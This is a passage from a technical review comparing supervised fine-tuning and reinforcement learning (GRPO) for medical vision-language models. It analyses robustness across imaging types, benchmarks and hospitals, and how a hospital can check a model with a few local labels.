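| B, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |

The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Option A earned a point for its format but still has a negative advantage, because the rest of the group scored higher on average.

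The program then changes the weights to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D(π ‖ π_ref),

where G is the number of answers in the group and ρᵢ is the current probability of answer i divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clipping limits each update. With ε = 0.2, the first term stops rewarding any further increase once a good answer has become 20% more likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities π have drifted from those of a frozen reference model, π_ref. The constant β sets the price of that drift.

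If every answer in a group earns the same reward, which happens often, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When the correct answer has a probability of 1%, the chance of sampling it at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%. Dong and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, and about four in five groups were entirely right or entirely wrong during the first pass through the data. Before training, their model failed to solve nearly three quarters of the open-ended training questions even in 16 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the model the answers to such questions directly.

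The same limitation is a reason to expect GRPO to be robust. It mostly reweights answers that the model already gives, and the drift penalty discourages larger changes, so it should overwrite less of what the model learned earlier. Lai and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning encourages shortcuts because it ties the output directly to the final answer. This argument is weaker because their accuracy reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model that correctly guesses the usual answer from the question gets the same reward as one that reads the image.

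### Training on one type of image or question

Lai and colleagues tested shifts much like those in SURE-VQA. They used the open part of OmniMedVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark built from existing medical image collections. It has 88,996 questions on 82,059 images of eight types: CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, skin photographs, retinal photographs, optical coherence tomography and microscopy. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general-purpose VLM, on one imaging type at a time and tested each version on all eight. They then did the same with five question types, such as anatomy, diagnosis and lesion grading.

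| Average accuracy | Eight imaging types | Five question types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, no fine-tuning | 38.1% | 42.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 63.4% |
| GRPO | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| GRPO, unseen types only | 66.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, no fine-tuning | 68.1% | 72.6% |

The published GRPO averages include tests on the imaging type used for training, where accuracy is usually above 90%. The fourth row leaves those tests out. Lai and colleagues report only averages for the supervised models, but if those models also scored about 97% on their own imaging type, they would average about 48% on the other seven, and GRPO's lead would grow from 16 points to 18. The correction therefore doesn't weaken the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. However, their claim that the small model outperforms one with 36 times as many parameters no longer holds, because the small model scores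 lower on types it was not trained on.

It is less clear what the model learned. Training on skin photographs raised its accuracy on MRI from 38.6% to 67.4%, though skin photographs contain almost no information about MRI. Much of the gain probably came from features the two question sets share, such as the answer format and the way the wrong options are written. In the question-type experiment, the model named the imaging type correctly about 98% of the time, whatever its training. On the other four question types, its accuracy averaged 62% when it had not been trained on the type being tested.

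The benefit does not seem to depend on written reasoning either. A version trained with GRPO to give only the answer averaged 72.5% across imaging types and 68.8% on unseen types. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model without good examples of medical reasoning relies on patterns learned from general-purpose data, which can cause errors on medical images.

They report no learning-rate search for either method. In SURE-VQA, a tenfold change in the learning rate could ruin a supervised model, so some of the 16-point gap may come from the choice of learning rate.

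### New benchmarks as the shift

Two other studies compared the approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and treated whole benchmarks as out of distribution. In *GMAI-VL-R1*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 multiple-choice questions from 95 public datasets. They trained the supervised model to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o had written for each question, and gave the RL model only the questions and correct options.

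*CAPO* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained on about 17,000 questions and extended GRPO's reward. A correct answer earns 0.8. The model earns another 0.1 if it is right with the real image but wrong with a corrupted copy, and 0.1 if GPT-4o judges that the answer follows from the reasoning. The corrupted-image reward targets the question shortcuts described earlier, because a model that ignores the image can't earn it.

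| Test set | Status in the study | Base model | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GMAI-VL-R1** | | | | |
| OmniMedVQA | In distribution | 58.4% | 66.3% | 61.0% |
| GMAI-MMBench, validation | Out of distribution | 40.0% | 39.7% | 43.1% |
| GMAI-MMBench, test | Out of distribution | 40.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |
| MedXpertQA | Out of distribution | 20.3% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | Out of distribution | 28.5% | 33.0% | 34.0% |
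| MMMU, health questions | Out of distribution | 55.3% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| **CAPO** | | | | |
| SLAKE and three other datasets | In distribution | 66.0% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| OmniMedVQA | Out of distribution | 66.1% | 60.7% | 69.2% |
| MMMU, health questions | Out of distribution | 54.7% | 51.9% | 60.0% |

OmniMedVQA is in distribution for Su and colleagues, who trained on similar data, and out of distribution for Jiang and colleagues, who did not. Supervised fine-tuning beats RL on it in the first study and falls below the base model in the second. Both results fit the argument that supervised fine-tuning works better on data similar to its training data.

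RL's lead in GMAI-VL-R1 is clear only on GMAI-MMBench. On the other out-of-distribution sets, it amounts to two questions out of 150, three out of 288 and five out of 2,000. Even on GMAI-MMBench, some of the gain may come from giving valid answers more often rather than from reading images better. On counting questions, where random guessing scores 24.1%, RL raised accuracy from 9.5% to 26.5%. Su and colleagues present this as evidence of deeper understanding, but the base model and the supervised model, which scored 2.0%, did far worse than chance, probably because many of their responses contained no valid choice.

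CAPO's results depend on its extra rewards. Ordinary RL, with the accuracy reward alone, scored 65.4% on OmniMedVQA, just below the base model's 66.1% but nearly five points above supervised fine-tuning. On MMMU, it raised accuracy from 54.7% to 57.2%. Jiang and colleagues had also removed training questions that the base model got right in all or none of ten attempts. This filter suits RL, which learns nothing from such questions, but it removes examples that supervised fine-tuning could have used.

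A smaller study shows the same pattern with LoRA. In *RARL*, Pham and Ngo (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B on 716 cases with physician-checked explanations. GPT-4o mini marked the answers. On test cases from the same source, supervised fine-tuning scored 64.9% and RL 61.5%. On two datasets that neither model had trained on, RL scored higher than supervised fine-tuning, with 51.6% against 43.1% on SLAKE and 49.8% against 13.8% on VQA-Med 2019.

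### A gain at Stanford and a loss at the NIH

In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about RL. They trained MedGemma-4B to write a short analysis of a chest X-ray and then list the findings. The task is multi-label classification rather than VQA, but it resembles the list questions in MIMIC-CXR-VQA.

Training had two stages, both with images from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. First, the model imitated 2,000 analyses by Gemini 2.5, which had received the correct labels but had instructions to reason as if it hadn't. Then came GRPO on 1,000 other images, with four answers per image. One of the two reward rules they tried was the overlap between the predicted findings and the true ones:

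J(Y, Ŷ) = |Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Y ∪ Ŷ|.

If the true findings are an enlarged heart and oedema, and the model lists an enlarged heart and pneumonia, the overlap is 1/3. The researchers named the final model ChexReason. LoRA changed only the language model, and the image encoder stayed frozen.

Berger and colleagues tested the models on 518 images from CheXpert, the Stanford collection, and 488 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare findings count as much as common ones. GRPO raised macro-F1 on CheXpert from 0.282 to 0.346 but lowered it on the NIH images from 0.299 to 0.243. They conclude that GRPO fits the model to the labelling scheme that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share, and makes it rely less on features that transfer between institutions.

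Berger and colleagues also tested NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a model from Nvidia. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, trained it on about 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports that a language model had rewritten in the style of radiologists thinking aloud, and then applied GRPO. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.755 on CheXpert to 0.297 on the NIH images. Berger and colleagues attribute the problem to RL itself, because this model failed in the same way as their own despite having 50 times as much training data.

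### The same comparison on nine labels

The published CheXpert average covers 14 labels, but the NIH average covers only the nine that the two collections share. Berger and colleagues publish the score for each label, so we can recompute the CheXpert average on the same nine.

| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, nine shared labels | NIH, nine shared labels | Change on the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
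| MedGemma before this training | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 | −20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 | +13% |
| After supervised fine-tuning and GRPO (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 | −11% |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.298 | −57% |

When only the nine labels are counted, ChexReason's fall between the two test sets shrinks from 30% to 11%, and GRPO's gain on CheXpert shrinks from 0.064 to 0.010. Most of the published gain came from a label outside the nine, lung opacity. The original MedGemma scored 0.748 on that label, supervised fine-tuning cut the score to 0.161, and GRPO brought it back to 0.743. Across all 14 labels, ChexReason's scores differ from the original MedGemma's by only 0.03 on average, compared with 0.15 for the supervised model. GRPO's gain on CheXpert therefore seems to come mainly from undoing the effects of supervised fine-tuning rather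 than from specialising on the benchmark.

The validation results also fit poorly with the idea that the model was over-optimised for its training labels. On 500 held-out MIMIC-CXR images, the better of the two GRPO runs raised macro-F1 only from 0.253 to 0.258. Micro-F1, which pools all the labels and so favours common findings, fell from 0.415 to 0.391. With the best of nine prompts and without further training, MedGemma had reached a macro-F1 of 0.270 and a micro-F1 of 0.524.

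The drop in F1 on the NIH images remains after the recalculation, because both models' scores there already covered the same nine labels. Seven of the nine fell after GRPO, including an enlarged heart (0.440 to 0.312) and a collapsed lung (0.416 to 0.317). This is the strongest part of the argument, but with so few images even a difference of 0.056 is uncertain, and Berger and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If a finding appears in ten images and the model detects it in three, with five false alarms, its F1 is 6/18 = 0.33. Detecting one more case raises that to 8/19 = 0.42 and the nine-label average by 0.010, which is as large as the CheXpert gain. About six such changes would equal the NIH drop.

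NV-Reason-CXR's results add little evidence that RL causes the drop between datasets. Its score falls by more than half on the nine labels, but Berger and colleagues did not test a version without GRPO, so the supervised stage could equally be the cause. It still does about as well on the NIH images as the best model in the comparison. MedGemma loses 20% between the two test sets before either stage of ChexReason's training, a larger drop than ChexReason's. The two collections also label findings differently, which could lower any model's score.

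### What could reconcile the results

Most of the favourable studies compare RL with supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model. Berger and colleagues instead compare supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. They did not apply GRPO directly to MedGemma, so their results do not show whether RL or supervised fine-tuning would transfer better on its own.

Jiang and colleagues also tried supervised training on written reasoning before RL. Compared with RL alone, this improved performance on familiar datasets but made it significantly worse on unfamiliar ones. They suggest that the supervised stage narrowed the range of answers that RL could then explore. Dong and colleagues found a similar drop on unfamiliar data with Qwen3-VL-8B but almost none with InternVL3-8B, whose accuracy on unfamiliar open-ended questions was 25.0% with RL alone and 24.9% with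 a supervised stage first.

Dong and colleagues' 2026 experiments are the closest to a like-for-like comparison of supervised fine-tuning and RL, because the base model, LoRA settings and 12,893 training questions stayed the same. Their RL method was GSPO, which is closely related to GRPO but computes the probability ratio ρ for the whole answer instead of for each token. They used OmniMedVQA as the unfamiliar data source.

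| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unfamiliar open-ended questions | Unfamiliar yes-or-no questions, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.9% | 63.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 47.1% |
| GSPO | 22.8% | 60.8% |

On unfamiliar data, RL outperformed supervised fine-tuning only on yes-or-no questions, where supervised fine-tuning pushed the model below the 50% chance level. The two approaches tied on unfamiliar open-ended questions. On familiar open-ended questions, supervised fine-tuning led by eight points, averaged over three seeds. In this experiment, RL was more robust because it did less harm, but the model also learned less about the training data.

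How readily the starting model can already produce correct answers may explain more of the disagreement. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If each attempt is right 10% of the time, independently of the others, Pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Such a model's first answer is usually wrong, but most sets of 16 samples include a correct one for GRPO to reinforce.

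Jeddi and colleagues trained models by RL on one task from each of three groups of small, standardised medical images and tested them on other tasks. Accuracy rose on the training task and often on closely related ones, such as those showing the same organs from another angle. When the imaging type changed, accuracy barely changed and Pass@16 sometimes fell slightly. This conflicts with the large gains across imaging types that Lai and colleagues found with Med-R1. A plausible reason is that their training and test questions all came from one benchmark, so the model could reuse its way of answering even when the images had little in common.

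In the same study, a simple classifier trained on the frozen image vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised pneumonia with 92.5% accuracy, while the full model, asked directly, was right only 50.5% of the time on a balanced test. The vectors contained the information, but the model did not turn it into correct answers. RL can help with that if some sampled answers are correct, but it did not consistently improve the vectors themselves.

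Jeddi and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring Pass@K on a small set of target cases. If it is low, they use supervised fine-tuning to teach the missing answers before applying RL. They tested this order on OctoMed, a model with extensive supervised medical training. RL on 8,000 questions raised its average over six benchmarks from 62.2% to 64.9%, with gains on four, no change on one and a small loss on another. This shows that RL after supervised training does not always reduce performance on data outside the RL training set, although OctoMed's earlier training may have included material similar to some of these benchmarks.

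To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train MedGemma in four ways on the same MIMIC-CXR images: supervised fine-tuning alone, GRPO alone, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The last version matters because ChexReason was trained on 1,000 more MIMIC-CXR images than the supervised model that outperformed it. Testing all four on NIH images that radiologists had relabelled under the CheXpert scheme would show whether GRPO had learned the features of one hospital's patients or only its labelling conventions.

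## What happens when a model moves to another hospital

ChexReason's contrasting results at Stanford and the NIH are hard to explain because a new hospital usually brings different machines, image processing, patients, disease frequencies, report language and labelling rules all at once. SURE-VQA's patient-group splits, by contrast, stayed within one hospital.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH and a network of Indiana hospitals. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Two departments at Mount Sinai used machines from different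 manufacturers, and one stored its images with the shades inverted, so air looked white. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

Labelling rules account for part of that gap. The Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Researchers using the same collection can also choose different rules. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues, 2026) counts an uncertain finding in CheXpert as present, while *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) counts it as absent. For PadChest, a Spanish collection, researchers also have to translate the reports or map the hospital's own 174 labels to the findings they want to test.

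Even within one hospital, scores can change greatly with the choice of labels and cases. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports results on two test sets from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. On the first, which has labels checked by radiologists and excludes missing and uncertain ones, the MedGemma models average an F1 of 89 to 90 over five conditions. On the second, which uses the labels published with the collection, they score 40 to 42.

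### How disease frequency alone changes accuracy

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of images with a disease in which the model reports it, and specificity (Sp) is the share of images without the disease in which the model correctly reports none. If a fraction π of the images show the disease, then

accuracy = π × Se + (1 − π) × Sp.

Suppose that a model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 for pneumonia at both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its ability to detect pneumonia is the same at both, but its scores are not:

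| | Mount Sinai (34.2% pneumonia) | NIH (1.2% pneumonia) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 95% |
| Share of "pneumonia" answers that are right | 86% | 13% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of always answering "no pneumonia" | 66% | 99% |

The model appears to work better at the NIH when measured by accuracy, but much worse when measured by F1. In practice, sensitivity can change too, for example because milder cases are harder to detect.

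Both effects appear in *CXR-LLaVA* (2025), in which Lee, Youn and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to write chest X-ray reports, mainly using MIMIC-CXR, and tested it on images from Boston and Indiana. Averaged over six findings, accuracy rose from 0.86 in Boston to 0.90 in Indiana and specificity rose from 0.89 to 0.93, but sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.63 and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.56.

These figures imply that about 10% of the scored labels in Indiana were positive, compared with more than a third in Boston. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Boston values, the lower share of positives alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.57. The fall in F1 therefore doesn't show that the model became worse at detecting disease. The fall in sensitivity is better evidence, although a difference in labelling could also have caused it.

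### Models that recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks, an older type of image classifier. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. How common the disease is within a single hospital does not directly affect AUC. A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. One trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained.

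A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on a combined test set. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. The high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined set were from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other images. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUC of about

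0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

To test whether networks use this information to predict pneumonia, the researchers varied how common the disease was at each hospital in the training data, while keeping it at 5% overall. With 5% at each hospital, AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because that collection has only 39 pneumonia cases. Still, the results are strong evidence that the networks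 learned to use the hospital as a clue, because the researchers changed little else.

Classifiers sometimes lose less performance than this when they move to another hospital. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports losses of only 0.9 to 2.7 AUC points when newer image classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR were tested on the NIH and Stanford collections. A model trained at one hospital cannot learn to exploit differences between hospitals, although it could still exploit differences between departments.

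### Traces of the source in newer image encoders

Bouaziz and colleagues looked for similar signals in August 2026. Despite the paper's title, they mostly studied small image encoders, some paired with a text encoder. None of the models answers questions.

The researchers first trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on NIH labels and tested it on seven findings in CheXpert. When they trained only the final layer, AUC was 0.82 with an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and 0.87 with one pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays. Training the encoder's last block as well raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.88. They no longer have results from repeated runs, so the differences could partly be chance. They also don't report the matching scores on NIH images, so we can't calculate how much performance was lost in the move.

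A second experiment trained encoders to match PadChest images with text, then tested them on OpenI, the Indiana collection. The encoders had to pick the right text for each image from 6,800 entries. Their first choice was right for 0.06% or 0.02% of images, depending on the starting encoder, compared with 0.015% by chance. This is weak evidence of a failure to transfer, because the same encoders were right for only 0.15% and 0.07% of images on PadChest, with 15,000 entries. The test also counts a choice as wrong if it has the same wording as the correct entry but a different index. A supplementary table gives 0.13% for an OpenI pool of the same size, and the paper does not explain the difference.

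The third experiment tested whether image vectors contain traces of an image's source. OpenI has no hospital labels, so Bouaziz and colleagues used the names of the folders that held the images. A simple classifier could recover the folder names from the frozen image vectors. The method that removed most of this information also reduced performance on the medical task the most. The experiment shows that the vectors retain information about how the collection is organised, but not that the folders correspond to hospitals or that a VQA model would use this information to answer. Testing whether a VQA model uses it would require an experiment like the one in which Zech and colleagues varied disease frequency.

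### The 2026 audit of three models

*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B (a chest X-ray specialist) and LLaVA-Med 1.5 (the medical base model in SURE-VQA) on images from three institutions. It used the models as released, without fine-tuning them at any of the hospitals, so it doesn't compare fine-tuning methods.

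| Collection | Studies scored | Frequency of the six findings |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 3,066 | 19% to 97% |
| OpenI (Indiana) | 3,851 | 0.4% to 9.7% |
| PadChest (Spain) | 4,998 | 0.1% to 9.3% |

The six findings were a collapsed area of lung, an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema, fluid around the lungs and air around the lungs. The researchers collected each model's judgments from its usual output and separate yes-or-no questions that allowed only a one-word answer, 345,642 judgments in total.

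The error rates of MedGemma and CheXagent often differed between hospitals. Each model was tested on six findings across all three pairs of hospitals, which gives 36 comparisons for each type of error. After correction for multiple testing, 23 of the 36 differences in the false-positive rate and 24 of the 36 in the false-negative rate were statistically significant. For example, CheXagent's false-positive rate for a collapsed area of lung was 56 percentage points higher in Boston than in Indiana.

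Moving between hospitals often changed the two models' errors differently. False-positive rates differed significantly for at least one model in 17 combinations of finding and hospital pair, but for both models in only six of them. Yu and colleagues infer that the change depends on the model as well as the hospital, since both models had the same images and labels. Part of the mismatch is probably due to how readily each model reports a finding. A model that almost never reports a finding as present has few false positives at any hospital, so its false-positive rate can't differ much between them.

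MedGemma was an extreme case of this in Spain, where its usual output reported no findings in 21,862 judgments. CheXagent missed every positive case for five of the six findings there, although in Boston it had missed only 8% to 44%, depending on the finding. LLaVA-Med's usual output reported no findings at any hospital in 60,070 judgments, so its accuracy was exactly 1 − π, but the model answered "yes" to every one-word question about the same findings. The prompt may partly explain these results, since Yu and colleagues tried only one. But Lee and colleagues had similar trouble with LLaVA-Med and left it out of their comparison because it wrote nearly identical reports for different X-rays.

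The frequency effect also helps explain the audit's most striking result. Based on results at the other two hospitals, a developer would have expected one model, apparently MedGemma in Boston, to agree with the labels 97.0% of the time, but it agreed only 60.2% of the time. Always answering "absent" would score above 90% for every finding in Indiana and Spain, so the 97.0% was not good evidence that the model could detect disease.

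All these results measure agreement with each hospital's labels, not clinical correctness. Yu and colleagues scored only findings that the labels marked as definitely present or absent. This removed none of MedGemma's judgments in Indiana or Spain but 79% in Boston, where the labelling software often recorded a finding as uncertain or unmentioned. Only 18 Boston images labelled as having no collapsed area of lung remained for MedGemma. An "absent" label may therefore mean something different at each hospital.

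One of the researchers also read 150 of the studies without seeing the models' answers and agreed moderately with the labels (kappa 0.50). The sample was chosen to include many suspected errors, so agreement on ordinary images may be higher.

### Question-answering models fine-tuned at one hospital

Few papers have tested a VQA model at a different hospital from the one where it was fine-tuned. As of December 2026, most of them seem to be by the same two researchers, who used the same pair of hospitals each time. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma 4B with LoRA on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR and tested it on PadChest. They applied LoRA to either all 34 layers of the language model or only five.

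| MedGemma 4B | Boston, 196 questions | Spain, 861 questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 84.7% | 78.7% |
| LoRA in all layers | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| LoRA in five layers | 80.6% | 91.4% |

Chance could explain why the model in the table looks far more robust when fewer layers are changed. When the researchers trained the five-layer version with five random seeds, its accuracy in Spain ranged from 52% to 92%, and the all-layer version's 66.2% falls well inside that range. Accuracy in Boston ranged only from 78% to 87%, so a developer testing only in Boston would have had little warning of this instability.

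The mix of answers also makes the results look better than they are. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports that "yes" is the correct answer to 81% of what appear to be the same 861 questions, so always answering "yes" would score higher than both the released model and the all-layer version. In this second paper, the released MedGemma scored only 42.3% on PadChest, compared with 78.7% in the first. The cause is unclear, but it may be image processing, because PadChest's 16-bit files need rescaling before the image encoder can use them.

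The same paper tested the models with and without the image. On PadChest, the released MedGemma gave the same answer both times for 43% of questions, and a five-layer LoRA version did so for 72%. The increase suggests that fine-tuning made the image matter less, although an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. A model can keep relying on the question when it moves to another hospital. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) sorted models, including one that always answered "yes", by how they use the image on Boston questions, and found the same categories on CheXpert.

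*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a more modest result, using 250 PadChest questions with a balanced mix of answers. Five-layer LoRA lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 82.3% in Boston and raised it from 66.4% to 69.4% in Spain, but neither change is convincing with so few questions. The released model already scored 18 points lower in Spain than in Boston, so the LoRA fine-tuning did not cause this gap.

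Related work on classification covers more hospitals. Poudel and colleagues studied BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. They used LoRA to fine-tune its image encoder separately on each of four collections, then tested each version on all four. The table shows the average AUC for five findings.

| Fine-tuned on | NIH | CheXpert | VinDr (Vietnam) | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
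| No fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| NIH | 0.771 | 0.694 | 0.794 | 0.845 |
| CheXpert | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.580 |
| VinDr | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| PadChest | 0.722 | 0.673 | 0.812 | 0.887 |

Scores within a column use the same test images and labels. Fine-tuning on the NIH or PadChest images improved performance on all four collections, while fine-tuning on CheXpert worsened it on all four, including CheXpert itself. Poudel and colleagues suspect that the CheXpert labels are the cause, particularly the rule that counts uncertain findings as present. With only one seed, some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the results suggest that the choice of training hospital can determine whether LoRA improves or worsens performance at other hospitals.

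Some seemingly relevant studies do not test a change of hospital. *MedProb* tests transfer between VQA benchmarks, which differ in their questions and image types. *FM²* (2026) simulates cooperation between institutions by splitting public VQA datasets, in one case by imaging type. No study appears to have compared full fine-tuning, prompt tuning, LoRA and (IA)³ on the same medical VQA task across hospitals.

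### Checking a model with 25 to 200 local labels

A hospital can measure a model's reliability on its own images before relying on it. Yu and colleagues tested a procedure for models that give a verdict without a confidence score. The hospital takes a sample of the model's verdicts, obtains a reference label for each one and records whether the two agree. It then estimates how often they agree for each finding, separately for each verdict, such as "oedema present" and "oedema absent". Yu and colleagues recommend repeating the check whenever the model, the hospital or the way of asking changes.

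With 25 to 200 labels, some of these groups contain very few judgments. One simple solution, the beta-binomial method, combines the local count with a prior estimate based mostly on other hospitals:

estimated agreement = (y + α)/(n + α + β),

where y of the n local judgments in the group agree with their labels. The constants α and β act like additional past judgments. Suppose that the prior is 90% agreement with the weight of five judgments, so α = 4.5 and β = 0.5. If only four of ten local judgments agree, the estimate is 8.5/15 = 57%. As the local sample grows, the prior matters less.

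The researchers treated each hospital in turn as the new one and scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average of (estimated agreement − c)², where c is 1 if a judgment agrees with its label and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always using the beta-binomial method gave a score of 0.0853, and a logistic model fitted only to the local labels gave 0.0855. Using one overall agreement rate for every judgment gave 0.1177.

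They also tried adaptive selection, which chooses among seven methods based on how well each did in rehearsals at the other two hospitals. It scored 0.1083, worse than either simple method, and the two simple methods scored too close together to rank. Each choice relied on only two rehearsals, and each rehearsal could use only one other hospital, while the real test could use two. The result is a reason to avoid elaborate selection with little data, but it doesn't prove that such selection can never work.

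The estimates are also less certain than they appear. Yu and colleagues used the beta-binomial method to calculate ranges that should have contained the number of agreements in the remaining test data 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 87% of the time overall, 78% in Boston, and 82% for judgments that a finding was present. Even 200 labels spread evenly over 12 groups leave about 17 per group, and with 17 labels, an observed agreement of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points.

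A random sample can also miss the most serious failure. If a finding appears in 2% of images, 200 random judgments about it include only about four positive cases. A model that always outputs "absent", as MedGemma did in Spain, would match about 98% of the labels and seem highly reliable. A hospital should therefore also collect images known to show each important finding and measure sensitivity on them separately.

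## Ways to make fine-tuning more robust

A hospital can use a small set of local labels to detect that a model is unreliable, but this doesn't repair the model. Researchers have tried to prevent the problem during training, either by limiting how far fine-tuning changes the weights or by changing the training data. The best-tested methods come from work on everyday photographs, while most of the medical proposals have been tested only on artificial changes to the data.

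### How fine-tuning can damage useful features

Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained one way full fine-tuning makes a model worse on unfamiliar data. They studied image classifiers in which a pre-trained network turns each image into a vector of features and a new output layer turns the features into a prediction. The output layer usually starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor. Full fine-tuning corrects these early errors by changing the features as well as the output layer, even if the features were already good.

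In a simplified linear model, the prediction is f(x) = vᵀFx, where F extracts the features and v is the output layer. For one training example with the correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error is

∂L/∂F = 2(vᵀFx − y)vxᵀ.

Each update changes F only along the direction of the training input x. If an unfamiliar input u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and its features Fu never change. The output layer adapts to the training data's new features, so it no longer suits the old features of u. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

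A small example shows how training the output layer and the pre-trained feature together can cause errors on new kinds of input. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pre-trained feature is x₁ + x₂, so the output layer only has to learn a weight v of 2. Every training example has x₂ = 0. If v starts at 0 and is trained together with the feature in very small steps, v ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.60x₁ + x₂. The model is correct on every training example, because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it gives 1.25 instead of 2. Training v alone would have given the right answer for both kinds of input.

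Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on ten image datasets with natural shifts. Compared with training only the output layer, full fine-tuning raised average in-distribution accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy from 66% to 59%. Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Full fine-tuning could still perform better when the pre-trained features were poor or the shift was small.

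### Two remedies

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the output layer first and everything else afterwards:

1. v₁ = argminᵥ L(v, F₀), with the pre-trained features F₀ frozen;
2. minimise L(v, F) over both parts, starting from (v₁, F₀).

By the second stage, the output layer already fits the task fairly well, so the errors that drive changes in the features are small. Compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, the features changed 10 to 100 times less, and accuracy was about one percentage point higher in distribution and ten points higher out of distribution.

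The other remedy leaves training alone and corrects the weights afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged each weight's values before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁.

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the original and fine-tuned weights, and λ is usually 0.5. The method, WiSE-FT, produces a single model that runs no slower than the original. The table shows its accuracy with a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

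| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
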